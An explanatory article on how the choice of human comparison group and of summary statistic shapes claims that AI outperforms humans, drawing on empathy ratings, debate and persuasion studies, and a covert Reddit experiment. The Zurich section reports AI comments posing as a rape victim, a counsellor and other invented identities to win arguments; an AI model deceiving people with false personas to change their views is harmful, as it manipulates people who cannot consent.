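# Choosing human comparison baselines in AI-versus-human performance studies

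## What does a human baseline measure, and how does it set the headline ratio?

A human baseline is the measured performance of a chosen group of people on a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's performance. Baselines are especially important for tasks such as persuading someone, comforting someone or advising a worried patient, because these tasks often have no answer key and human performance is the closest available standard. Studies that make these comparisons tend to become known for a headline ratio, the claim that the AI was N times better than humans. That ratio depends not only on the AI but also on which people supplied the baseline, the conditions they worked under, who judged the results, and how the researchers reduced two sets of scores to one number.

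One of the best-known headline ratios comes from medicine. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, reported that 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions were rated empathetic or very empathetic, against 4.6% of doctors' answers, a ratio of 9.8. The doctors were volunteers replying to strangers on AskDocs, a Reddit forum, and they wrote their replies before anyone set out to grade them for empathy. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, was struck by how curt the replies were. To someone who feared that a change in bowel habits meant cancer, one doctor wrote: "This does not sound like cancer. I would advise stop googling." The advice may have been sound, but the doctor does not seem to have been trying to show empathy.

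### The people who supply the baseline

The comparator is the group of people who supply the baseline, here the forum's volunteer doctors. A rater is a person or model that scores both the AI's and the humans' answers. Ayers and colleagues used licensed health professionals as raters rather than patients, and they concede that patients may judge empathy differently. Some experiments do not need raters. In most persuasion studies, the person whom the AI or human tries to persuade states an opinion before and after the attempt, and the score is the change in that opinion.

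Researchers choose from a few kinds of human comparator. The cheapest is the average forum user, who posted for their own reasons before researchers collected the text. A crowd worker does short tasks that researchers pay for through an online platform, usually for a flat fee and with little at stake. A paid and incentivised person is a crowd worker who also gets a bonus that depends on the result, and so has a reason to try. A professional does the task for a living, though the AskDocs doctors show that what professionals produce in their spare time can differ from their work. A top performer has won a tournament or championship. A friend or polite acquaintance is someone a person would actually talk to about a quarrel or a lump. Researchers seldom measure friends, because strangers are much easier to pair up on a website.

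The choice of human baseline can change the headline ratio even when the AI systems and the scoring stay the same. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far a text conversation moved people's agreement with a policy, compared with a control group that had a neutral chat. They reported the effect in percentage points (pp), the difference between two percentages or two scores out of 100. The AI moved opinion by about 12.9 points, compared with 4.7 for randomly recruited crowd workers, 7.2 for the top tenth of a persuasion tournament, and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. It would be accurate to report that the AI was 2.7, 1.8 or 1.6 times as persuasive as humans, depending on which of these groups was the baseline.

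Many evaluations don't make clear what sort of people produced the human score, or give no human score at all. *HumanVQA* (2026), an audit of tests for models that answer questions about images, found that 49 of 101 benchmark reports give a human baseline, and only one of those 49 states a time limit for its human participants. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that the humans in AI research are often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers, and that "human level" then means the level of that sample. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, asks benchmark makers to say whether the human figure comes from an average group or an expert one, which is the least a reader needs to know to interpret a headline ratio.

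### Three claims, three comparators

There is no single correct comparator, because people use these comparisons to support different claims.

A claim about current alternatives means that the AI does better than what people would otherwise get. Ethan Mollick named this standard in One Useful Thing's *The Best Available Human Standard*, where he argues that the AI should be compared with the best human actually able to help in that place and at that moment. He accepts that an experienced business partner or coach would beat the chatbot, but most people have neither. In education, health care and mental health, he writes, "for many people, the Best Available Human is nobody." The right comparator is whoever would really have answered, under their usual time pressure and with their usual manner. The doctors on AskDocs are therefore a fair comparator for a person about to post there, and arguably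 a generous one, since Ayers and colleagues used only questions that a doctor had answered. The same baseline is not relevant to a patient with a family doctor who knows them.

To claim that an AI exceeds human ability is to claim that it does better than skilled, motivated and equipped people can. Beating an everyday comparator doesn't support this claim, because people who aren't trying don't show what people can do when they try. Losing to one would be informative, since an AI that loses to distracted volunteers is unlikely to beat focused specialists. The comparator has to be strong, and researchers have to check its strength on the task itself, because a job title is a poor guide. The professional canvassers whom Hackenburg and colleagues hired had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers, yet they moved opinion by 6.9 points, about as much as the crowd workers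 who had come through the tournament.

A claim about human norms is a claim that an AI behaves differently from how people usually behave. Claims about sycophancy, the tendency of an AI to agree with, praise or excuse its user more than is warranted, are partly of this kind, since one natural way to judge whether a chatbot flatters is to look at how often people side with each other in the same situation. Testing such a claim requires a good sample of ordinary people's responses, rather than those of champions or specialists. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) finds that a surprising number of tests of "human-like" AI contain no human data. Its first recommendation is to take the reference answers from real people, with their errors and disagreements left in. Researchers must still choose which people to sample, because friends are kinder than forum users and both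 ways of responding are normal.

A figure gathered to support one claim can mislead when it is used to support another. For example, Collins notes that tests compare AI with the humans we have, while debates about replacing doctors usually invoke an imagined physician with excellent judgement and a lovely bedside manner. The AskDocs ratio supports a claim about the alternatives available to users of one forum in October 2022. Anyone who treats it as a finding about how empathetic doctors can be has changed the comparator without noticing.

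### Ratios, differences and the pull of zero

Suppose the comparator is settled. The same two scores can still produce very different headlines.

The two basic ways to compare two proportions are to divide one by the other or to subtract, as *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023) explains for medical reviewers. For empathy on AskDocs, dividing 45.1% by 4.6% gives a ratio of 9.8, and subtracting gives a difference of 40.5 points. The same raters scored the quality of information as good or very good in 78.5% of the chatbot's answers and 22.1% of the doctors', a ratio of 3.6 and a difference of 56.4 points. The chatbot's lead was therefore larger in empathy when measured by the ratio, but larger in quality when measured by the difference.

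The disagreement comes from the size of the human score. That score is the ratio's denominator, so the ratio grows without limit as the score nears zero. The chatbot's 45.1% would be about 45 times a human score of 1%, and 451 times a score of 0.1%. A high human score limits how large the ratio can get. Because 22.1% of the doctors' answers passed on quality, the quality ratio could not have exceeded about 4.5, let alone reached 9.8, even if every chatbot answer had passed. *What's the Risk* points out that 0.2% against 0.1% and 90% against 45% both give a ratio of 2, although the gaps are 0.1 and 45 percentage points.

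Small denominators also make ratios unstable. The doctors' 4.6% is nine answers out of 195, and Ayers and colleagues give it a 95% confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) of 2.1% to 7.7%. If the chatbot's score stays fixed, the headline ratio is about 21 at the low end of that range and about 6 at the high end.

The AI's lead over humans and the ratio of their effects can move in opposite directions, as they did when Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their opinion experiments five to ten months later. Right after the conversation, the AI's effect in this group had been 12.9 points and the human persuaders' 7.3, a lead of 5.6 points and a ratio of 1.8. By the follow-up, the effects had faded to 1.9 and 0.4 points, so the lead had shrunk to 1.5 points while the ratio had risen to nearly 5. The later ratio has no real meaning because the interval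 around the humans' 0.4 includes zero, so it would be misleading to report that the AI's advantage more than doubles with time.

Cochrane, the network that reviews medical evidence, warns in its training slides that a ratio also changes depending on whether it counts successes or failures. In the AskDocs comparison, 95.4% of the doctors' answers and 54.9% of the chatbot's fell short of empathetic, so the doctors' answers were 1.7 times as likely to fall short. The 9.8 ratio comes from the same data but counts the answers that were empathetic.

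### Where the pass mark falls

The ratio between the AskDocs percentages also depends heavily on the choice of cut-off. Three raters scored each answer's empathy from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted an answer as empathetic if its average score was at least 4.

The usual way to measure the gap between two groups without a cut-off is the standardised mean difference (SMD), which is the difference between their average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. If the scores in both groups follow a normal, bell-shaped curve with the same SD, an SMD can be converted directly into percentiles and probabilities. *Investigative Interviewing Research* works through an example with an SMD of 0.5, in which the average member of the better group scores higher than 69% of the weaker group, and a random member of the better group outscores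 a random member of the weaker group 63.8% of the time.

The gap can also be calculated from the pass rates. If scores follow a normal curve, the doctors' 4.6% pass rate for empathy puts the cut-off 1.68 SDs above their average. The chatbot's 45.1% pass rate puts the same cut-off 0.12 SDs above its average, so the two averages are 1.56 SDs apart. For quality, the cut-off was 0.77 SDs above the doctors' average and 0.79 SDs below the chatbot's, which again gives a gap of 1.56 SDs. On these assumptions, the "9.8 times" for empathy and the "3.6 times" for quality reflect the same gap. The table below keeps that gap fixed and changes only the pass mark.

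| Pass mark, in SDs above the doctors' average | Doctors passing | Chatbot passing | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the doctors' median) | 50% | 94.1% | 1.9 | 44 pp |
| 0.77 (as for quality) | 22.1% | 78.5% | 3.6 | 56 pp |
| 1.68 (as for empathy) | 4.6% | 45.1% | 9.8 | 41 pp |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 17.4% | 28 | 17 pp |
| 3 | 0.135% | 7.5% | 56 | 7 pp |

A stricter standard thus makes the machine look more superhuman, while in the last two rows most of its own answers fail as well.

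Real scores are never exactly normal, and these were not equally spread. The test statistics that Ayers and colleagues report imply actual SMDs of about 1.9 for empathy and 1.3 for quality. The empathy gap was therefore about 1.5 times the quality gap, whereas the headline ratios differ by a factor of nearly three. The paper also reports the share of answers with an average score below 3. For quality, this was 27.2% of the doctors' answers and 2.6% of the chatbot's, a ratio of 10.6. For empathy, it was 80.5% and 14.9%, a ratio of 5.4. At this lower cut-off, the ratio is larger for quality than for empathy, the reverse of the headline result.

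The SMD still depends on the comparator. Its denominator is the spread of scores, which is small when the people in the group are very similar, and a small spread inflates the SMD just as a low human score inflates a ratio. Percentiles depend on the group too. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), suggests reporting an AI's standing as the share of a human sample it outperforms, with the sample representative of adults with at least upper secondary education. An AI at the 94th percentile of that group could be below the median of a group of specialists.

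### Odds, and a figure that newspapers misread

Many papers report an odds ratio instead of a ratio of proportions or a difference between them. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 75% chance is odds of 3 to 1. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's, and for common events it is much larger than the ratio of proportions. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives the example of a trial in which 73.8% of one group and 51% of the other had a malaria test. The ratio of proportions is 1.45 and the odds ratio is 2.7. For AskDocs empathy, the ratio of proportions is 9.8 and the odds ratio is 17.

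An experiment on debating shows what can go wrong. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired crowd workers with either a person or the model GPT-4 for short online debates. When GPT-4 had some personal data about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more with the other side were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between two people. The paper restates this as GPT-4 being more persuasive 64.4% of the time, "given that they were not equally persuasive". (In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), *Author Correction*, they withdrew a claim that the personal data had made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive than it was without them; the 81.2% stands.)

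The 81.2% increase and the 64.4% win rate express the same result. An 81.2% increase in the odds means an odds ratio of 1.812. Read as odds of winning, that is 1.812 wins for every loss, or 64.4% of decided contests (1.812/2.812). Two equally good debaters would each win 50% of decided contests, so 64.4% should be compared with 50%, not with zero. The 64.4% also excludes draws, which can be common when people give their opinion on a five-point scale. If a third of comparisons were draws (an invented figure), GPT-4 would come out ahead in 43% of all comparisons and the human in 24%.

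Press coverage misstated what the figures meant. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, a page that carries the publisher's press release, describes GPT-4 as more persuasive "64% of the time" in one paragraph and "64.4% more persuasive" in another. Gizmodo printed the second version. Ticong (2025), in *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans*, wrote that the AI was "81% more likely to shift opinions", which treats an increase in odds as an increase in probability.

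How far off that is depends, once more, on the human baseline. With P₀ for the chance of success in the human group and OR for the odds ratio, *A review of risk concepts and models* gives the conversion:

ratio of chances = OR / (1 + (OR − 1) × P₀)

If human debaters succeed 10% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.812 raises the chance of success to 16.8%, a relative increase of 68%. If they succeed 50% of the time, it rises to 64.4%, an increase of 29%. If they succeed 80% of the time, it rises to 87.9%, an increase of 10%. "81% more likely" is roughly accurate only when humans almost never succeed.

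### Beating the average and beating the best

The comparisons so far are between an AI and the average of some group. Readers often take "better than humans" to mean better than every human, which is a different finding and needs a different test. Burnell and colleagues distinguish these claims by treating the sample's median, 99th percentile and maximum as separate thresholds.

The gap between the average and the best person in a group depends partly on the group's size. A larger group tends to have a better top scorer, even if its members are no more able on average, so it is easier for an AI to beat the best human in a small study. In a University of Washington table for normally distributed scores, the expected best of five people is 1.16 SDs above the average, the best of ten is 1.54 above and the best of 39 is 2.15 above. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard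 deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives about 2.5 SDs for a hundred people and 3.2 for a thousand. An AI that scored 1.56 SDs above the average person, as in the AskDocs example, would be about level with the best of ten people and nearly a full SD behind the best of a hundred.

Whether the AI outperforms the best human also depends on how much people differ. In text-based persuasion, they seem to differ little. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that individual persuaders of the same class vary by a standard deviation (SD) of about 0.7 points. The best of 56 elite debaters should therefore be about 1.6 points above the group's average, well below the AI's lead of 4.6 points over that average. If the SD were 3 points, the best debater would be expected to be nearly 7 points above the average and would comfortably beat the AI, even with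 both averages unchanged.

Identifying the best person is harder than estimating the average, because whoever scores highest is usually lucky as well as good. Burnell and colleagues hesitate to use the sample maximum for the related reason that its uncertainty is difficult to quantify. To reduce the effect of luck, Hackenburg and colleagues pulled each persuader's estimate towards the average of their class. This produced 318 estimates for 275 people, because some debaters took part twice. The highest was 4.0 points below the AI's. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 were nominally above the AI's at the usual threshold of statistical significance, where chance alone would produce about 16. This is good evidence that the AI beat the best of the people who took part, as well as their average. It does not cover people who did not take part, and the researchers suggest that experienced salespeople,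 negotiators or politicians might have done better.

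## How much does AI out-persuade ordinary forum users?

Two well-known tests of AI persuasion take their human baseline from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue them out of it. A poster who finds a reply convincing answers it with a delta (Δ) and explains how their view changed. *Winning Arguments* (2016), an early study of the forum, reports that a bot confirms each award and keeps a leaderboard, and that people other than the original poster can also give deltas.

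The forum appeals to researchers because real people with real opinions decide who has persuaded them. But posters don't award deltas only for full reversals. *Change My View?* (2026) separates these from modified views and from concessions, where the poster grants a good point without fully changing their mind. An 18% success rate on this forum therefore doesn't mean that 18% of posters abandoned their opinion.

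### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on the forum without telling its users. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes how they randomly assigned posts to three versions of the AI. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their Reddit history. Both used a mix of three models from 2024. The community-aligned version was OpenAI's GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had won deltas.

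The researchers commented on 1,061 posts, discarded those that were later deleted, and analysed the remaining 478.

| Who wrote the comment | Share winning a delta | 95% interval | Ratio to forum users | Lead over forum users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 | 15.3 pp |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 | 14.1 pp |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 | 6.3 pp |
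| Forum users | 2.7% | 2–3% | 1 | – |

This is where the claim that AI is "three to six times" as persuasive as humans comes from. The personalised and generic versions performed too similarly to show that the personal data helped. Oddly, the version trained to write like successful forum users did worst.

The forum's moderators protested in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that they would have refused permission. The university formally warned the principal investigator but defended the value of the findings. The researchers abandoned the study after the backlash, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash*, so the figures come from an extended abstract rather than a full paper.

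### What the 2.7% contains

Random assignment covered only the three AI versions. The human rate comes from whatever forum users happened to post, so the comparison between AI and humans is observational.

For the human baseline, the researchers pooled all top-level comments (direct replies to the original post). This was sensible because the forum's rules require these comments to challenge the poster's view, while replies further down may agree with it. The scoring was also generous in one respect, since a top-level comment counted as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion below it. But the pool includes everyone who commented, however briefly or carelessly, and the baseline measures how often a single comment succeeds rather than how often the forum as a whole does. In the threads from 2013 to 2015 that *ARGUS* (2026) draws on, posts averaged about 50 comments and 0.57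 deltas. That is only about one delta per 90 comments, even though changes of mind were fairly common on the forum.

The AI comments usually arrived early, about 15 minutes after the post. The researchers report that their results held when they controlled for this delay, so speed probably doesn't explain the AI's lead.

A bigger difference is that the AI system wrote 16 drafts for each post and submitted only the winner of a knockout tournament judged by a language model, a method called best-of-n selection. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a normal curve and the judge ranks them perfectly, the best of 16 will be about 1.77 SDs above the average draft. If the judge's ranking has a correlation of only 0.3 with what really persuades people, the gain is about 0.5 SDs. The researchers didn't test a version that posted its first draft, so nobody knows how many deltas the selection added.

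Publishing only the best of 16 candidate comments could have helped the AI a lot. If 16 forum users' comments were collected on each post, and each independently had a 2.7% chance of earning a delta, at least one would succeed on 35% of posts. A perfect judge who always picked that comment for publication would make forum users about twice as persuasive as the personalised AI. The true gain would be much smaller, because real judges are imperfect and deltas probably cluster among posters who are easy to persuade. Still, the table compares selected AI comments with unselected human ones.

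The AI could also claim any life story that suited its argument. Its accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the AI's comments and found a first-person claim to some identity in 42.9% of them. Forum users can lie too, but an honest one can draw only on their own life. Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether the comments with invented identities won more deltas, and the published comments are not labelled by which version of the AI wrote them, so it is unknown how much the false identities contributed. They are unlikely to explain all of the AI's advantage, because Jaidka and Ahmed also found that the AI relied more on outside sources, and less on personal experience, than human commenters did.

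### The missing posts

The researchers excluded 583 of their 1,061 posts (55%) because they had been deleted. They don't say whether they also excluded human comments on deleted posts. This could matter a great deal, because a poster who deletes a thread probably didn't award deltas in it.

In a worst case, the human baseline includes deleted posts, nobody won a delta on them, and they attracted as many comments as the others. The human success rate on surviving posts would then be 6.0% (2.7% divided by 0.45), and the three ratios would fall from 6.7, 6.2 and 3.3 to 3.0, 2.8 and 1.5. The real correction is likely to be smaller, and none is needed if the researchers treated both groups alike.

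Some evidence suggests that the choice of posts inflated the AI's success rate. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, including comments that the analysis left out. That rate, 7.7%, is about half the average of the three rates in the table and 2.8 times the human rate.

*We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, a critique in the University of Melbourne's magazine *Pursuit*, objects that the study did not control for deleted posts, trolls or other bots. If other people's undisclosed bots were also commenting, the human baseline included some bot comments.

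### Against the forum's most successful arguers

The researchers also compared the AI with expert users, a stronger baseline. They defined experts as users who had earned at least 30 deltas before the year leading up to the experiment and posted at least 30 comments during that year. For each expert, they calculated the share of those comments that won a delta. On this measure, the personalised AI ranked at the 98th percentile of experts, the generic AI at the 96th and the community-aligned AI at the 75th.

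Two of the three versions of the AI had a higher success rate than nearly all of the forum's experienced debaters, which largely answers the objection that the AI beat only careless, occasional commenters. Luck even helps the humans in this comparison, because someone with just 30 comments needs only six deltas to reach 20%, a higher rate than any version of the AI achieved.

The comparison has other problems. The experts wrote in their spare time and had no judge to choose among 16 drafts, as the AI did. Earning 30 deltas also takes persistence as well as skill, since a user who succeeds with 1% of comments will reach 30 after about 3,000 comments. And the researchers don't specify whether the individual rates cover only top-level comments. If they include later replies, a user who takes five comments to persuade a poster scores 20% despite having succeeded.

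The researchers showed that the AI outperformed experienced hobbyists on one forum, but they did not compare it with professional canvassers or competitive debaters. Their evidence therefore does not support their conclusion that it had surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness".

### OpenAI's version of the test

The *o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), the safety report for OpenAI's model o1, describes a test that used the same forum without posting on it. OpenAI collected old posts along with "existing persuasive human responses", and had its models write their own replies to the posts. Human evaluators then read a post with either a human or an AI reply and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 evaluations.

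The human baseline here was stronger than in the Zurich study because it included only persuasive replies. But the measure of persuasion was weaker, because the evaluators graded arguments addressed to someone else and nobody had to change their mind. A human reply that had persuaded a particular poster by addressing their doubts could seem much less persuasive to the evaluators.

OpenAI placed o1 and three of its other models in the "80–90th percentile" of humans, and set the threshold for clearly superhuman performance at the 95th. It concluded that o1 was about as persuasive as human writers but did not outperform the top ones. OpenAI (2025) reported the same result for o3-mini that January.

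OpenAI defines this percentile as the probability that a random AI reply scores higher than a random human reply. Ranking the AI among people would instead require the share of writers whom the AI usually beats, which can be a very different number.

The score doesn't show whether o1 outperformed the top human writers, because different spreads of ability among the writers can produce the same score. Suppose 100 writers each contribute the same number of replies, and an AI scores 85 by beating a random human reply 85% of the time. Each writer might beat the AI 15% of the time, which would make the AI better than all 100. Or 70 writers might never beat it while the other 30 beat it half the time, which would make those 30 its equals. By the same arithmetic, an AI could reach OpenAI's superhuman line of 95 while one writer in ten was just as good, and an AI that fell short of that line at 85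 could be better than every writer.

The same gap appears in real data from the Zurich study. The personalised AI had a higher success rate than 98% of the forum's experts. But if one of its comments is paired with a random human comment, and ties count as half a win, the AI's chance of winning is only about 58%. Roughly 80% of such pairs would tie because neither comment would earn a delta. Zurich's 98th percentile and OpenAI's 80th to 90th are therefore not positions on the same scale.

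In February 2025, OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* still included the forum test, with the same result, but the company wrote that it was rethinking how to assess persuasion. It argued that real influence campaigns also depend on how content is personalised, distributed and repeated over time. OpenAI's later *GPT-4.5 System Card* dropped the forum test but kept two games that test whether one model can get money or a secret word out of another. Neither game has a human baseline.

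In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the risks it covers. The framework covers only severe harms, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and the company decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria. It said it would address persuasion through usage rules and misuse investigations instead. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer specifically evaluate its models' persuasive abilities, and the system card OpenAI (2025) published the next day for o3 and o4-mini has no persuasion test.

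### When forum users are the right comparator

Ordinary forum users are a weak baseline for claims about human ability, but they are the right one for studying what happens when bots start posting in a forum. A bot's comment competes with the comments that members would otherwise read, most of which are not by experts. Because this comparison is with current alternatives, the pooled human rate is close to the right measure.

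Best-of-16 selection and invented identities are not unfair advantages for this purpose either, because anyone running a covert influence campaign could use both at little cost. Unlike participants in paid studies, the posters in the Zurich experiment held the opinions they were defending and did not know that anyone was studying them. The researchers report that no user voiced a suspicion that the comments came from an AI.

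The result holds up fairly well on this narrower question. Even after the worst-case correction for deleted posts, the personalised and generic AI versions received deltas about three times as often as the average human comment.

A bot wouldn't necessarily triple the number of people who change their minds. Posters can give more than one delta, and some who gave one to the AI might have given one to a human who made the same point later. To find out how many more people the bots persuaded, the researchers would have needed to leave a random share of posts without any AI comment and count how many of those posters changed their minds anyway.

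## What remains of the persuasion advantage against paid, selected and expert humans?

The Zurich researchers compared their AI with unpaid forum users who wrote in their spare time. In other experiments, the humans had more reason to try or were more skilled at persuading. The AI's lead over those people is usually smaller, and in one set of debates it disappeared.

### Paid crowd workers and experienced debaters

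Salvi and colleagues used one of the weaker baselines. Their 900 participants were crowd workers whose pay did not depend on persuading anyone. The 81.2% increase in odds has a 95% interval of 26.0% to 160.7%, so GPT-4 would win between 56% and 72% of decided contests. Without personal data about its opponent, GPT-4's increase was 21.9%, with an interval from a 16.2% decrease to a 77.3% increase. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 without personal data was more persuasive than a crowd worker.

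In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had participants take a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, while chatting with a human persuader. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and persuaders earned money whenever the quiz taker chose the answer the researchers had assigned, which could be right or wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the human persuader for another group of quiz takers, and a fifth of quiz takers worked alone. The 2026 revision, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, has a more cautiously worded title and adds a second model.

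Compared with people who took the quiz alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. The human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction, so Claude's effect was 1.6 to 1.9 times theirs. Quiz takers gave the answer the persuader argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human, a ratio of only 1.1, but those figures include many answers they would have given anyway.

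The second model, DeepSeek v3, was better than humans at misleading people but had no significant advantage overall (62.6% against 59.3%). Claude's lead also shrank by about one point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to roughly 4 by the tenth question. Quiz takers who had confidently resisted a wrong answer from Claude followed its advice less often afterwards, while those who had resisted a human showed no such change.

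Liu and colleagues argue that unmotivated human participants can make an AI look better than it is. Their experiment had no unpaid persuaders, so it can't show how large this effect is. The bonus doesn't seem to have made the human persuaders try very hard, since they wrote about 14 words per question while Claude wrote about 70.

Experienced debaters did better, though against an older model. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 written debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters judged each debate, and the AI's win rate was roughly even, at 51.2%. Its average score placed it sixth of the 21 debaters, but each human had only about five debates, so some of the five who ranked above it were probably lucky. The raters generally scored the AI higher than the humans for presentation, such as clarity and confidence,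 but about the same for convincingness, evidence and originality.

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, an earlier experiment with 4,955 participants, found that political messages written by GPT-4 rivalled those of human persuasion experts and surpassed them on some issues. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a review of seven studies from 2023 to 2025 that found AI and humans about equally persuasive on average. AI's lead over expert humans is therefore a recent result, from newer models in live conversation.

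### Five human groups and one task

The main evidence for that lead comes from a paper that Hackenburg and colleagues first released in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy proposals, using three questions scored from 0 to 100. A website then randomly assigned each person to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the control condition. The two sides exchanged typed messages for up to ten turns, typically over 14 minutes, and the participant rated the proposal again. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

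In the control condition, participants had a neutral chat with GPT-4o. Comparing each group with the control group removes any drift in ratings caused by answering the same questions twice. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, and the researchers instructed them to persuade by giving information, the strategy that had worked best in earlier research.

The human groups differed in pay and preparation as well as skill.

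| Group | People | Hourly pay | Bonuses | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | None |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | Prizes of up to £1,000, plus about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, about 13 tournament conversations |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Prizes of up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | Prizes of up to £1,000, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research, about 5 practice conversations |
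| Coached debaters | 43 | £30 | Prizes of up to £1,000, plus about £10 per conversation | About 16 paid hours in total, half of them coaching, and about 25 conversations |

The random laypeople were crowd workers, chosen to be representative of the UK population. The researchers had 1,154 such people compete over four rounds and 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the top tenth as tournament winners. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm. Every elite debater had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, and all the other groups used the same positions.

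The bonus for each conversation was £15 multiplied by the person's effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone as persuasive as the AI would have earned the full £15.

The coached debaters were members of the elite group who came back for two four-hour sessions. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved opinion and what the AI would have written at any point in it.

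### The lead over each group

| Human baseline | Human effect over control | AI's lead | Ratio of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp | 2.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp | 1.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp | 1.8 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp | 1.6 |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp | 1.4 |
| Coached debaters, against an AI held to human speed and length | 9.7 pp | 0.0 pp | 1.0 |

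Replacing random laypeople with elite debaters cuts the AI's lead by 44%, so the weaker baseline inflated the AI's advantage in these conversations. But the AI at full speed still beat every group, and even against the coached debaters the 95% interval for its lead is 2.5 to 5.7 points.

The table may understate the benefit of coaching. The two rows for coached debaters use the AI's score from the second study, while the other rows use an average across three studies. In the first study alone, the AI led the elite debaters by 6.0 points, so the comparable change in its lead is from 6.0 to 4.1 points. The debaters improved by an estimated 1.0 point, with an interval of −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have had no effect.

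The reasons some human groups were more persuasive than others are also unclear. The tournament winners moved opinion by 2.5 points more than random laypeople, but they had more talent, more practice and better pay. Pay alone can't explain the ranking, since the canvassers earned far more per hour than anyone else but were no more persuasive than the tournament winners.

No individual's estimated persuasiveness exceeded the AI's. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a less than 0.1% chance that another person drawn from any of the groups in the first two studies would beat it. This calculation assumes that ability within each group is normally distributed. Their statistical model detected no differences in ability among the elite debaters, so they used the average spread across the groups instead. The estimate is reasonable for people like those who took part, but it can't rule out an exceptional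 persuader of some other kind.

### Slowing the AI to human speed

The elite debaters wrote about 54 words per reply in about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote about 294 words in under a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, the researchers added a version of the AI that had to write at roughly the debaters' speed and length.

Speed was easy to control, because the website could hold back each reply for about 92 seconds, with some random variation. Length was harder, since the models only loosely followed instructions about word counts. The researchers therefore adjusted the requested length every day to bring the overall average to the debaters' level. With Ē for the debaters' average length, M for the AI's average so far and p for the share of the data already collected, the next day's target was:

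target = (Ē − p × M) / (1 − p)

Suppose the goal is 51 words per message, and the AI has averaged 60 over the first 40% of the data. The next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. In the end, the slowed AI averaged 55 words, close to the coached debaters' 59.

The slowed AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one and about as persuasive as the coached debaters (95% interval for the difference from the debaters: −1.7 to 1.6 points). Because the researchers randomly assigned participants to the slowed or unrestricted AI, this is strong evidence that speed and length together produced much of the AI's advantage. It doesn't show which mattered more.

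### Does the AI win by making more claims?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive because its long, quick messages contain more checkable factual claims. They used an automated system to count the claims in each conversation and check them online. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once they adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was no longer statistically significant.

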